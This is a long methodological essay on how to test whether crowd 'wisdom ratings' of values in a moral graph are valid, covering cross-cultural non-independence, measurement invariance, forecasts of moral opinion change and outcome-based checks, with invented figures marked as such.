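In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, asked how many of those societies had arrived at their customs independently and how many had copied them from a common source. Anthropologists still call this *Galton's problem*.

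Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how much modern nations resemble each other because of location and shared ancestry. Neighbouring nations are alike because ideas spread locally and the climate is similar. Distant nations can be alike because they share ancestors. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but they have similar languages and customs because both descend from one Polynesian population. For measures such as wealth, or how traditional a nation's values are, location and ancestry often explained more than half of the differences between nations.

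Researchers seldom allow for this. Claessens and colleagues looked at 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8% tried to in any analysis. They also simulated national traits that had no effect on each other. When both traits clustered strongly by region, ordinary methods produced false positives up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. They then reanalysed 12 published correlations between national traits, and half became compatible with no relationship once they allowed for the problem.

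Those results are about correlations between one national trait and another. *How culturally unique are pandemic effects?*, a comparison of COVID-19's impact across cultures, reasonably argues that the problem is most evident in such correlations and that other kinds of conclusion may still hold. Shared ancestry wouldn't invalidate a finding that forty countries gave the same wisdom rating, but it would weaken the inference that they agree because they are right.

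### Forty countries that count as three

We can work out by how much. Suppose each country's rating of a transition reflects the real merit of the new value plus an error that comes from local opinion. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel when we average many countries. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they don't. When the errors of any two countries correlate at *r*, the average of *n* countries is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

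n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 40 countries whose errors correlate at 0.3, the *effective sample size* is 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 40 / 12.7, or about 3.

| Correlation between countries' errors | 10 countries count as | 40 countries count as | 200 countries count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

If the correlation *r* between countries' errors is 0.3, going from 40 countries to 200 adds almost nothing, because the effective number of independent countries can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 3.3. Eight unconnected countries would be better evidence than all 200. More raters in each country wouldn't help either, because they would only measure that country's error more precisely.

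If raters had no insight and each country's majority were equally likely to choose either side, the majorities in forty independent countries would all choose "wiser" about once in a trillion tries, while those in three would do so one time in eight.

Researchers can't work out *r* from the ratings. It measures only how similar the countries' mistakes are, and their ratings would also be similar if every country recognised the better value. Researchers would have to estimate *r* from something else, such as how far apart the countries are and how closely their languages are related, which Claessens and colleagues use to adjust their correlations.

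### Other reasons for countries to agree

Online recruitment makes samples from different countries less independent than the countries' histories would suggest. A student in Brazil and a student in Poland recruited through the same social network may have more in common with each other than with their own grandparents. The survey would then show that young internet users agree, possibly because they watch the same films and use the same websites.

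The moral graph method connects raters in another way, because GPT-4 writes the stories they read. If researchers used the same model to write each story and translate it into twenty languages, raters in every country would read the same argument for the new value, and a persuasive story would sway people everywhere. Local writers could avoid this by working from the accounts of people in their own country who had adopted the new value.

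Using a language model in place of foreign raters to save money would be worse. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief, describes a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues on surveys that test whether language models match particular cultures. The surveys gave unstable results, and the apparent match was often a product of the test's design.

Choosing countries with separate histories removes errors that spread by contact, but not biases common to all humans. For example, the order in which people see two moral cases changes the answers of philosophers and lay people alike, and it may well do the same in Peru and Japan.

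### What sixty societies praise

The best attempt to find agreement among separate societies is an anthropological study, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). It used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions that anthropologists had assembled to reduce Galton's problem. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographies, which are accounts by researchers who had lived in these societies, for passages on seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. Two of them and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis then judged whether each passage treated the behaviour as good or bad.

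Of 962 judgments, 961 were "good". The exception was a report from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid.

The agreement is remarkable, but the coverage was uneven. The readers found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies but approval of fair division in only 9. If a society had no passage on fairness, its view of fairness is unknown. The readers also counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" as approval. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that even this sample does not fully solve Galton's problem.

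The larger difficulty is that a wisdom rating compares two values, and people may well think both are good. Nearly every society might approve of both discipline and curiosity in children. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank one good thing against another, but their impression was that the rankings varied. Some societies seemed to put family above group and others group above family. Some had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others set revenge aside to keep the peace within the group. So societies agreed most about which things are good and seemed to agree less about how to rank them, which is the comparison people make in the moral graph.

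Some doubtful behaviours also receive universal approval. The behaviours counted as helping one's group include favouring its members, and those counted as reciprocity include seeking revenge. The view that a town should look after its own first would get wide approval in such a survey, whether or not it is wise.

### Trolleys in 42 countries

Two studies based on the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars, show how agreement and disagreement can coexist. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters, based on the strength of nine preferences such as sparing the young or sparing people who cross the road legally. One cluster included North America and much of Europe, and another included countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The third included Latin America, France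 and several territories that France once ruled.

France's former territories cluster with France, which is an example of Galton's problem. If we treated them as independent evidence, we would count French influence several times. Translation is a less likely cause of the clusters, because they also appeared among players who looked only at the pictures and not at the written descriptions.

Local conditions also seemed to influence the answers. Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than those in the Southern cluster. Players in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters. People who live with inequality may come to find it natural, as we would expect if moral opinion followed custom.

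The game's website also offered the older trolley problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, report the answers of 70,000 people to three of them, with at least 200 people in each country. The three were the side-track case, the footbridge case and a "loop" case, in which the side track leads back to the five workers and the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker standing there.

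| Case | Average share who would sacrifice one person to save five |
|---|---|
| Side track | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the level of support differed widely. People in the United States accepted the sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan. Part of the difference may come from *relational mobility*, or how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Across 23 countries, support for the sacrifice rose with relational mobility, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Where lost friends are hard to replace, looking untrustworthy does more harm, so people may keep such opinions to themselves or stop holding them.

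So social pressure may affect how many people accept each act without affecting which act they find worse. Similarly, pressure could determine which values people live by without changing which ones they consider wiser.

Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of the players were young, college-educated men, so the sample was far from representative. That probably doesn't explain the order, because earlier studies had found more support for the side track than for the footbridge in at least 30 countries. One study with large random samples in the United States, China and Russia had also found the smaller gap between the side track and the loop.

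But an order that holds everywhere may still be a mistake. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic processes of human thinking rather than to culture. A consequentialist could say that one person dies instead of five in all three trolley cases, so people in 42 countries share an irrational dislike of pushing someone. A deontologist could say that they have all noticed that it is wrong to use a person's body as a tool. Both accounts predict the same data, so a survey in a 43rd country wouldn't help us choose between them.

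### Does "wiser" translate?

Raters in different countries can agree or disagree because they were answering different questions. To ask whether someone became wiser, a German translator can choose *weiser*, which suggests the wisdom of a sage, or *klüger*, which is closer to "cleverer". A rater might well think that a person became one but not the other. Psychologists say a measure has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in every group.

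Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, tested whether people in different cultures agree on whom they regard as wise. They questioned about 2,650 people, including university students in the Americas, Meitei speakers in India and Zulu speakers in South Africa. Each participant compared pairs of people, such as a teacher and a scientist, who faced a difficult choice with no clear right answer. For each of 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically, caring for others' feelings and controlling their emotions, participants said which of the two people would be more likely to show it. Afterward they rated how wise each person was.

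The characteristics fell into two groups. *Reflective orientation* included thinking before acting and drawing on past experience, while *socio-emotional awareness* included caring for others' feelings and recognising that one might be wrong.

To test invariance, the researchers first fitted a statistical model that let the link between each characteristic and its group differ among eight cultural regions, and then required the links to be equal. If "think logically" is as closely tied to reflection in Korea as in Morocco, this requirement should hardly worsen the model's fit. By a common rule of thumb, the fit can fall by up to 0.01 on an index where 1 is perfect. It fell by 0.021, but by only 0.010 when the researchers left three characteristics free to differ, which just meets the rule. One of the three, considering other people's perspectives, was grouped with socio-emotional awareness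 in China but with reflection in India.

So the questionnaire worked in roughly the same way everywhere, with exceptions. But the test looks at how the answers to many questions relate to one another, so it can't be applied to the single word "wise". For that word, the team relied on linguists, anthropologists and *back-translation*, in which one person translates a text and another translates it back so that the team can compare the result with the original.

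A moral graph also relies on a single question, so its designers would need to add others. After each story, they could also ask raters whether the character had become more learned, kinder or more respected. If raters who chose "wiser" mostly also chose "kinder" in one country but "more respected" in another, the two countries' wisdom ratings would be measuring different things.

Rudnev and colleagues studied a similar question and found fairly consistent results across eight regions. In all eight, people who seemed more reflective were rated wiser. Among people who seemed equally reflective, those who seemed more socio-emotionally aware were rated slightly less wise in five regions, with no clear difference in the other three. The regions also placed the ten people similarly on both traits, with an average correlation between regions of 0.97 for reflection and 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness.

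The 0.97 may have more to do with prestige than wisdom. Doctors and scientists scored highest on reflection, and people of higher social status consistently scored higher. Rudnev and colleagues point out that sociologists have long known that occupations have similar prestige across countries. Participants could therefore have agreed that a doctor is reflective just because people nearly everywhere look up to doctors.

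The participants judged people, so we can't be sure the same would be true of values. But many values in a moral graph concern how to treat a child, a friend or a frightened stranger. These are closer to socio-emotional awareness, on which the regions agreed less.

### Countries that live differently

The most useful transitions to test are those where the value people hold varies by country. Suppose researchers ask people in four countries about the move from Full Options to Own Words, the two ways of helping a friend with a hard decision. The fourth column shows what would happen if raters had no insight and each sided with their own value, or chose at random if they held neither.

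| Country (invented figures) | Hold Full Options | Hold Own Words | Rating if raters side with their own value | Rating the researchers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 45% | 68% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| D | 10% | 80% | 85% | 71% |

About 70% of raters in every country call Own Words wiser, although the share who live by it ranges from 10% to 80%. Local popularity can't produce that pattern. If the ratings had followed the share who live by it (the fourth column), we could conclude that raters were reporting their country's custom. This pair can distinguish judgments of wisdom from reports of custom in countries A and B, but the comparison also uses C and D, where we couldn't tell which we had from the same rating alone.

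A persuasive story would also produce similar results in all four countries, because it would move people equally. Other raters in each country should therefore read a story that leads from Own Words to Full Options, to check whether far fewer of them say yes. All raters should also say which value they would be proud to hold, in case people everywhere admire Own Words without practising it.

This would require many raters. With fifteen per country, roughly what each arrow had in the American trial, the margin of error on a rating of 70% is about 23 points, too wide to distinguish 70% from 50%. With 100 raters it is about 9 points. Testing one pair of values in both directions across four countries would then take 800 judgments. Testing a graph with 100 arrows would take 80,000, or about 27,000 participants judging three stories each. Testing a dozen pairs on which the countries are known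 to differ would make more sense.

People with different views may still agree on the reasons behind each view. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports such agreement across samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. But recognising that an argument about harm or freedom bears on a question is easier than judging which of two values is wiser, so this only hints at what a study of transitions might find.

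### What agreement and disagreement prove

John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned by some whole society. David Hume wrote in 1751 that people in all nations and ages have esteemed qualities such as justice, courage and friendship. Curry and colleagues place their study in this dispute and conclude that Hume was right. But someone could accept Hume's description and still doubt that the esteem is evidence of anything beyond human nature.

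Their own theory, that people approve of these seven behaviours because cooperation helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, gives a reason for doubt. The philosopher Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that if evolution shaped our values for survival, it would be a coincidence if they also matched moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks. We would then expect people around the world to agree whether or not such truths exist.

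Evolution shaped our eyes as well as our values, and we still trust two people who see the same lion. Seeing lions accurately kept our ancestors alive, so evolution made our eyes fairly reliable. The dispute is about whether judging values accurately had a similar benefit, or whether having values that led to more children was enough.

Street's argument threatens the moral graph less than some other accounts of morality, because the graph's definition of wisdom doesn't depend on moral truths that exist independently of people. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned it no longer needs to choose by the other. If evolution gave humans a need for company in grief, that need is part of what makes sitting with a grieving friend the wiser response. Agreement across countries could then be good evidence of what suits humans in general. But raters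 who all share a bias could still be wrong about which values they would no longer need.

Disagreement between cultures is no easier to interpret. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argued that moral codes differ because people come to approve of the way of life they already lead. He found this more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same moral truths, most of them badly.

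Two countries with opposite ratings could both be right, because one standard can require different things in different circumstances. Curry and colleagues' theory predicts that societies will rank values differently if they face different problems of cooperation. Tact may be wiser than frankness in a village where nobody can replace a lost friend, and frankness may be wiser in a large city. Every rating in a moral graph belongs to a context, so researchers should record the difference in circumstances as part of the context instead of averaging the two ratings.

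This reply can excuse any disagreement. Curry and colleagues explained the Chuuk exception by saying that respect for one kind of cooperative trait had outweighed respect for another. In a comment published with their article, the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote that he was unsure what would count against the theory. Researchers who explain a difference by circumstances should therefore use that explanation to predict something else. If tact is wiser where friends are hard to replace, people in close-knit villages in a highly mobile country should rate it much as people in less mobile countries do. If the villagers rate it as people in their country's cities do, the difference between countries is more likely to come from national custom.

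Societies with no contact sometimes agree on something terrible. The Romans and the Aztecs lived about a thousand years and an ocean apart, but both kept slaves, and most free people in both societies seem to have thought it normal. A survey of the two would have found agreement that shared ancestry, trade and translation could not explain. Adding other large states from either era probably would not have exposed the mistake, because many of them also kept slaves, and most people did not come to see slavery as wrong until centuries after the Aztec empire fell.

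## Do later raters move toward what earlier raters called wiser?

Most people eventually turned against slavery, and later opinion may expose other mistakes that a whole era shares. So one way to check a crowd's judgment that one value is wiser than another is to wait and see whether more people adopt the value it rated wiser. We would expect this if the crowd recognised a better value before most people lived by it, but would have no reason to expect it if the crowd only reported what was popular at the time.

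Nobody seems to have tested this with wisdom ratings, but researchers have forecast changes in moral opinion and scored their forecasts. Their results suggest what a test of the ratings would need.

### Asking again

Researchers could go back to the same 500 people after five years. This design, a *panel study*, comes closest to the moral graph's definition of wisdom, because someone who has moved from Full Options to Own Words has lived by both. But the first interview may have changed the participants, and some will drop out, perhaps mostly those who disliked the process.

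Most opinion polls use a fresh sample each time, which avoids both problems but gives only totals. If the share who hold Own Words goes from 10% to 15%, five people in a hundred may have adopted it, or twelve may have adopted it while seven gave it up. The second case would be a much worse sign for the value.

The General Social Survey has covered Americans since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered many countries since 1981, long enough for large shifts in people's views. Neither includes a question about which of two values is wiser, so any test on this scale has to use a substitute for the ratings. Changes in wealth, laws and populations over forty years could also explain shifts in the answers.

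### The test as an equation

For each arrow in a moral graph, researchers could take the people who hold either of its two values and work out what percentage hold the new one. In the invented example, 10 people hold Own Words and 60 hold Full Options, so Own Words starts at 14%. After some years the researchers measure this prevalence again and fit one equation to all the arrows:

change in prevalence = a + b × wisdom rating + c × starting prevalence + error

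The constant *a* captures any general drift toward new values, so that drift isn't attributed to the ratings. The coefficient *c* is negative if common values have less room to grow, and positive if people copy the majority. The *error* is whatever else affected that value's spread. The test depends on *b*, which measures how much more a higher-rated value spreads than a lower-rated one that started at the same prevalence.

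If the fit gives a = −8, b = 0.2 and c = −0.1, Own Words, with a rating of 70% and a start of 14%, should gain −8 + 14 − 1.4 = 4.6 points. Full Options, with a rating of 80% and a start of 67% against Clear Advice, should gain −8 + 16 − 6.7 = 1.3 points. If two values have the same start, the one rated ten points higher should gain two more points.

Without the prevalence term, a crowd with no insight could pass this test. If people copy the majority, common values spread, and ratings that only reflected popularity would predict that spread correctly. The discriminating pairs are again the useful ones, because popularity and the ratings predict opposite movements for them.

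The equation also needs a term for the earlier trend. Raters may notice that a value is coming into fashion and call it wiser for that reason, and the fashion may then continue. Measuring the trend takes at least one survey from before the ratings.

### Rare values that rise by luck

Suppose 5% of people hold each of twenty values, and researchers question 100 people. By chance, one value may turn up in two people and another in nine. In a new sample of 100, each should turn up in about five. The first value would seem to have more than doubled in popularity and the second to have nearly halved, though nobody changed their mind. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

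Sampling error can also make worthless ratings seem to predict which values will spread. Suppose 10% of people hold one value and 2% hold another, but a sample of 100 happens to include six holders of each. If raters favor their own value, the more common value will get higher ratings. The next sample of 100 should include about ten holders of the more common value and two of the other. The higher-rated value will then seem to have gained four percentage points and the lower-rated one to have lost four, so *b* comes out positive. Controlling for starting prevalence doesn't help, because the first sample wrongly put both values at 6%.

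Researchers can avoid this by questioning two separate groups at the start, using one for the starting-prevalence term and the other as the baseline for calculating the change. The second group would include about ten holders and two, as the later survey would, so the change would be close to zero. Its members should not be the raters, or the same luck would affect both the ratings and the baseline.

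The samples also have to be large. In the 2023 trial, a typical value was held by about six of 500 people, or 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.8%, researchers would need about 6,400 people in each survey. They could survey fewer people if they showed everyone both cards of a pair and asked which one they live by, because every participant would then add to the measurement.

### Forecasts of American opinion

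The best substitute for a wisdom rating is a measure called *argument advantage*. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) describe how they calculate it in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. They ask people a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and show them a list of general arguments, such as that someone acts unfairly. People tick the arguments that support their own answer, then the ones they expect the other side to use. For each argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty, the researchers take the share of people who ticked it in favour of an opinion and subtract the share who ticked it against. The average difference across these arguments is the opinion's argument advantage.

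The result is nearly the same whether the people asked agree or disagree with the opinion, so it doesn't just reflect how many people hold it. The theory is that opinions with an argument advantage gain support, and that a larger advantage brings faster gains.

The theory fits past changes well. The Swedish team behind it studied 74 issues, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development*. Support for gay rights grew faster than support for abortion rights, and Nautilus reports the team's explanation that considerations of harm and fairness are less clear-cut on abortion. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) later analyzed 35 American policies in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* and found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support. For example, removing books about homosexuality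 from libraries had an argument disadvantage, and support for it fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

But people supplied these argument measures after most of the changes had happened, so the winning side's arguments may have become more familiar because that side was winning.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson therefore forecast 102 opinions before new General Social Survey data came out, then scored the 60 that the 2021 survey included. They compared their forecasts with a guess that nothing would change and a guess that past trends would continue. The table also includes their retrospective forecast of 2018 from survey data up to 2010. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

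| Method | Typical miss, 2010 to 2018 (in retrospect) | Typical miss, 2018 to 2021 (in advance) | Direction right, 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | – |
| Past trend continues | 5.3 points | 5.4 points | 60% |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points | 68% |

In the advance test, argument advantage predicted the size of changes in opinion slightly better than a guess of no change and about as well as past trends. It got the direction right for about 41 of the 60 opinions, compared with about 30 expected by chance. But the 60 opinions cover only 21 themes, so they are not 60 independent tests.

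The pandemic forced the survey to switch from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%, so part of the apparent change in opinion came from different people answering. When Strimling and colleagues removed 14 opinions connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol, their success rate at predicting the direction of change rose to 76%. They chose to remove those opinions after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

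These forecasts suggest that ordinary people's judgments can contain information about where opinion is going, beyond how many people already agree. The survey answers predicted movement even though nobody was saying which opinion was wiser, so wisdom ratings need to do more than predict movement. They might predict it only because raters prefer values that are easy to defend by talking about harm and fairness. To test this, researchers could add argument advantage to the equation and see whether the ratings still predict anything.

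### One direction, or several?

Later work by the same group suggests that much of the world is moving the same way. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) estimated changes on 33 issues across 94 societies. In two planned tests, argument advantage correlated with the change at 0.87 (ten issues) and 0.54 (fifteen issues). When they repeatedly split the societies at random into two halves, the patterns of change in the two halves always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95.

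One clearly wrong prediction concerned whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The arguments favoured equal rights, but support fell. The researchers suggest that growing migration raised worries not captured by moral arguments.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) seems to conflict with this. It used World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had grown further apart on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries grew most, by 141%, on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

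| Country or territory | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong | Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Australia | Is obedience an important quality in a child? | 39% yes | 18% yes |
| Pakistan | Is obedience an important quality in a child? | 32% yes | 49% yes |

Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction at different speeds, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Both studies can be right about cases like this. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of cross-cultural research, likewise describes analyses in which values of personal freedom rose in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Strimling and colleagues also found faster movement in societies that rely more on arguments about harm and fairness.

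Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, so a difference in speed doesn't explain the gap between them. If earlier ratings were judged by later opinion, a crowd that rated obedience unwise in the 1980s would have been right in Australia and wrong in Pakistan. Researchers would have to say beforehand whose later opinion counts. They also couldn't treat each country as a separate confirmation, because Jackson and Medvedev found that neighbouring countries have become more alike.

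### Movement without improvement

Moral opinion can move steadily in one direction even if nobody learns which view is better. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment with 375 people and nine issues. The results support the hypothesis that arguments about care and fairness sway everyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity sway mainly conservatives. Strimling calls this effect a "built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

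An invented town with 200 liberals and 200 conservatives shows how the tilt works. Half of each group favours a reform that has the better fairness arguments, and everyone hears one argument from the other side. Ten of the 100 liberal opponents change their minds, but only five of the 100 liberal supporters do, because half of the arguments against the reform mean nothing to them. Ten conservatives switch each way. Support rises from 200 to 205, and conservatives then hear more arguments in its favour, so some of them follow. The reform would gain this support whether it was wise or foolish.

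Some trends are also hard to regard as growing wisdom. In the 2025 study, the odds that people would call it justifiable to keep found money rose by about 40% a decade in the 16 countries with data. Acceptance of parents beating children also rose slightly, although the arguments were against it. Anyone who treats later opinion as a standard has to accept these verdicts too or use their own moral views to pick out the good trends.

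Opinion can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of a population was born before 1970, and 20% of them hold the value Igniting Curiosity, while 60% of the younger half do. The overall figure is 40%. Twenty years later, half of the older group has died and been replaced by young people who hold the value at the 60% rate, so the overall figure is 50%, even though no parent has discovered that curiosity works better than discipline. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) separates change within birth cohorts from change between them for 283 items in the General Social Survey, and a test of wisdom ratings should do the same. The younger cohorts may still have the better value, perhaps because they grew up with the old one and saw its effects, but the totals can't show that.

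### When people see the verdict

Publishing the ratings could also lead later raters to agree with them. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much people change their judgments after seeing other people's verdicts without any arguments. They took 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault in a personal conflict. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and then judged them again. In between, three of the four randomly assigned groups saw information about the forum's verdicts. The fourth, a comparison group, did a different task and saw nothing about the verdicts.

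In the comparison group, 5.3% changed their judgment or lost confidence in it, compared with 15.9% of those who saw how the forum had split. The effect was mostly among people who learned that they were in the minority, 27.3% of whom changed their judgment or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of the majority. Among participants who saw only how certain each side had sounded, 18.5% did so if the other side was more certain than their own, compared with 5.3% if it wasn't.

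Chen and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the revised judgments were better. They also measured only immediate reactions, and people may go back to their old views by the next day.

A person who lives by Full Options and reads that 70% of raters call Own Words wiser is in much the same position as the outvoted participants. If six of the sixty people who hold Full Options switched after reading the figure, Own Words would go from 14% to 23% of the people who hold one of the two. Under the equation, that increase would count as a success for the ratings, even though publishing them had caused it.

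Published ratings should influence later raters more on some values than on others. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that people resist group pressure and persuasion more strongly when they see an attitude as a moral matter. Raters may therefore keep their views on abortion but move toward the published ratings on how to advise a friend. The ratings would then seem to predict later views best on the questions people care about least.

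AI systems could spread the rated values far more widely than a published table could. A chatbot trained on a moral graph would recommend the graph's top values in millions of conversations, and earlier experiments suggest that such advice can change people's moral judgments. If a later survey found that the public had moved toward the graph, the chatbot might have caused the shift.

Later raters could move toward what earlier raters called wiser even if nobody trained a model on the graph. GPT-4 wrote the stories that the 2023 raters read, and the public gets advice from the same company's models. If those models' output favours a value, the stories could raise its rating and the advice could make it more common. Keeping the ratings secret would not remove this link. Researchers would have to use stories by human writers and check whether the movement also appears among people who rarely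 ask a chatbot for advice.

### Sealing the ratings

Researchers can prevent some of these problems by sealing the ratings until the later survey is over. They could deposit the file with a third party and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Once the file is released, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the ratings. The 2023 ratings are already public, so a sealed test has to start with new ones.

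Later participants should not have taken part in the first round or seen its results, and the researchers should ask them about both at the end. The researchers could also publish the ratings for a random half of the arrows and withhold the rest. If prevalence moved toward the ratings only for the published half, publication would be the likely cause.

The researchers also need to register their predictions in advance, including the arrows, the equation, the countries, the size of *b* that would count as success, and the kinds of events that would justify leaving a question out. Strimling and colleagues could not have named the attack on the Capitol beforehand, but they could have set a rule for shocks of that kind. Their forecasts of American opinion run to 2030, so others can check them as new surveys arrive.

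### If opinion turns back

If opinion moves away from the values that the crowd called wiser despite all these precautions, the researchers should show the original stories to new raters. If the new raters still say that the characters became wiser, people may admire those values but find them harder to live by, perhaps because they work longer hours and have less patience for a friend's troubles. The fall in prevalence would then not count against the ratings.

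If the new raters say that the characters became less wise, either one of the crowds is mistaken or the situation has changed, as it may have with immigration. The reversal alone would not show which crowd was wrong, but it would show that a high rating can be temporary. If the earlier ratings had been public, a reversal would be more convincing than a confirmation, because publicity should have pushed opinion toward those ratings.

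How much any trend proves also depends on what we think wisdom is. A moral realist holds that some values are better than others whatever anyone thinks, so on this view a reversal means that at least one generation was wrong. Later opinion can then be evidence only if later people are better placed to judge, for example because they have tried both values or heard from people whom earlier debates excluded.

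A relativist holds that a value can be wiser only by the standards of some society or period. On this view, the turn against slavery was a change of standards, and people today condemn slavery by their own standards. Earlier raters who predicted where opinion would go were good at predicting taste, and a reversal would mean only that taste had changed again. A relativist and someone who believes in moral progress could agree on every figure in the survey and still disagree about whether anyone had become wiser.

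A relativist and a realist may still agree that someone who moved from Full Options to Own Words is better off by her own standards, and the realist would count that in favour of Own Words. Both therefore have reason to follow up with the people who changed and find out how they and their friends have fared.

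## Do the ratings predict how people fare?

If one value is wiser than another, people who adopt it, or the people around them, should tend to fare better as a result. Researchers could test the wisdom ratings' predictive validity by comparing them with how these people fare later.

Prevalence might forecast the same outcomes, though, since some values are common because they work. *Incremental validity* is the improvement a measure makes to a forecast that we could already make without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow people through 100 transitions and record how much better or worse off they become. The ratings correlate 0.50 with the outcome, prevalence correlates 0.45 with it, and the ratings and prevalence correlate 0.7 with each other. Prevalence alone accounts for 0.45², or 20%, of the variation in outcomes. Together they account for 27%:

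(0.50² + 0.45² − 2 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.1375 / 0.51 = 0.27

On their own, the ratings would seem to explain 25% of the variance in the outcome, but they add only seven percentage points to what prevalence already explains. Even ratings that reflected only popularity would correlate 0.7 × 0.45, or 0.32, with the outcome, and a researcher who never measured prevalence could easily publish that correlation as a success.

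### Do people go back?

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as wiser than an older one if someone who learns it no longer needs the older one. By that definition, a person who learns the wiser value should stop using the older one and not return to it. Nobody seems to have followed real people to find out whether this happens.

Researchers would need people who have recently moved between two values, in either direction. They would first have to confirm that these people had lived by both. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what a person choosing by it pays attention to, so an interviewer could check this by asking for details of particular choices. Each week for a year, the researchers would then message the participants to ask what they paid attention to the last time a friend wanted help with a decision. Coders who did not know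 which way anyone had moved would match the replies to the lists on the two values cards. If someone had moved from Full Options to Own Words but their replies matched the Full Options card again, they would have gone back.

Popularity and the ratings predict opposite results for this pair. If people drift toward the values of those around them, converts to Own Words should go back to their old value more often than converts to Full Options. If instead 15% of converts to Own Words and 40% of converts to Full Options went back, the ratings would have predicted the result correctly and popularity would not. Recording what people do also avoids part of the problem with Mill's competent judges, who may just prefer whichever value they reached last.

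But people can drop a value they still need. Someone who switches from Full Options to Own Words may never lay out all the choices again, while her friends keep learning too late about options nobody mentioned. So the researchers would have to check that her friends still get what Full Options gave them. This check would also identify people who have only shifted their focus to something else.

People may also stay with a worse value because it is hard to give up or because it dulls the discomfort that would have warned them. For example, a man who stops admitting his mistakes may never feel the need to start again, so the researchers could probably learn more from his wife than from him.

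### Every outcome assumes a theory of value

Measuring how people fare means deciding what counts as faring well, and philosophers disagree about that too.

| Outcome | What it assumes | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | What is good for people depends on what they want once they know how things turned out | Someone who learns to face her mistakes may regret more |
| Later endorsement of the choice | A person's considered judgment about her own life has authority | A convert judges the conversion by her new standards |
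| Well-being | People's welfare is what matters | Someone who reports her employer's fraud may lose her job and her sleep |
| Repaired relationships | Close relationships are good for people whether or not they want them | Some people are right to leave |

Regret also depends on luck. A woman who got excellent advice and moved abroad for a job may still regret the move because the firm collapsed. Luck matters less when researchers compare two large groups, since both should have about the same amount of it.

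The choice of well-being matters most. *Welfarism* is the view that how good a situation is depends only on how well off the people in it are. A welfarist can defend the woman who reported the fraud by pointing to the customers she protected. A deontologist would add that she had a duty to be honest even if it helped nobody. A questionnaire about her own well-being captures neither point, so a study that relied on it would tend to count values as wise when they keep the people who hold them comfortable. Researchers could at least also measure how the friends, children and customers fare.

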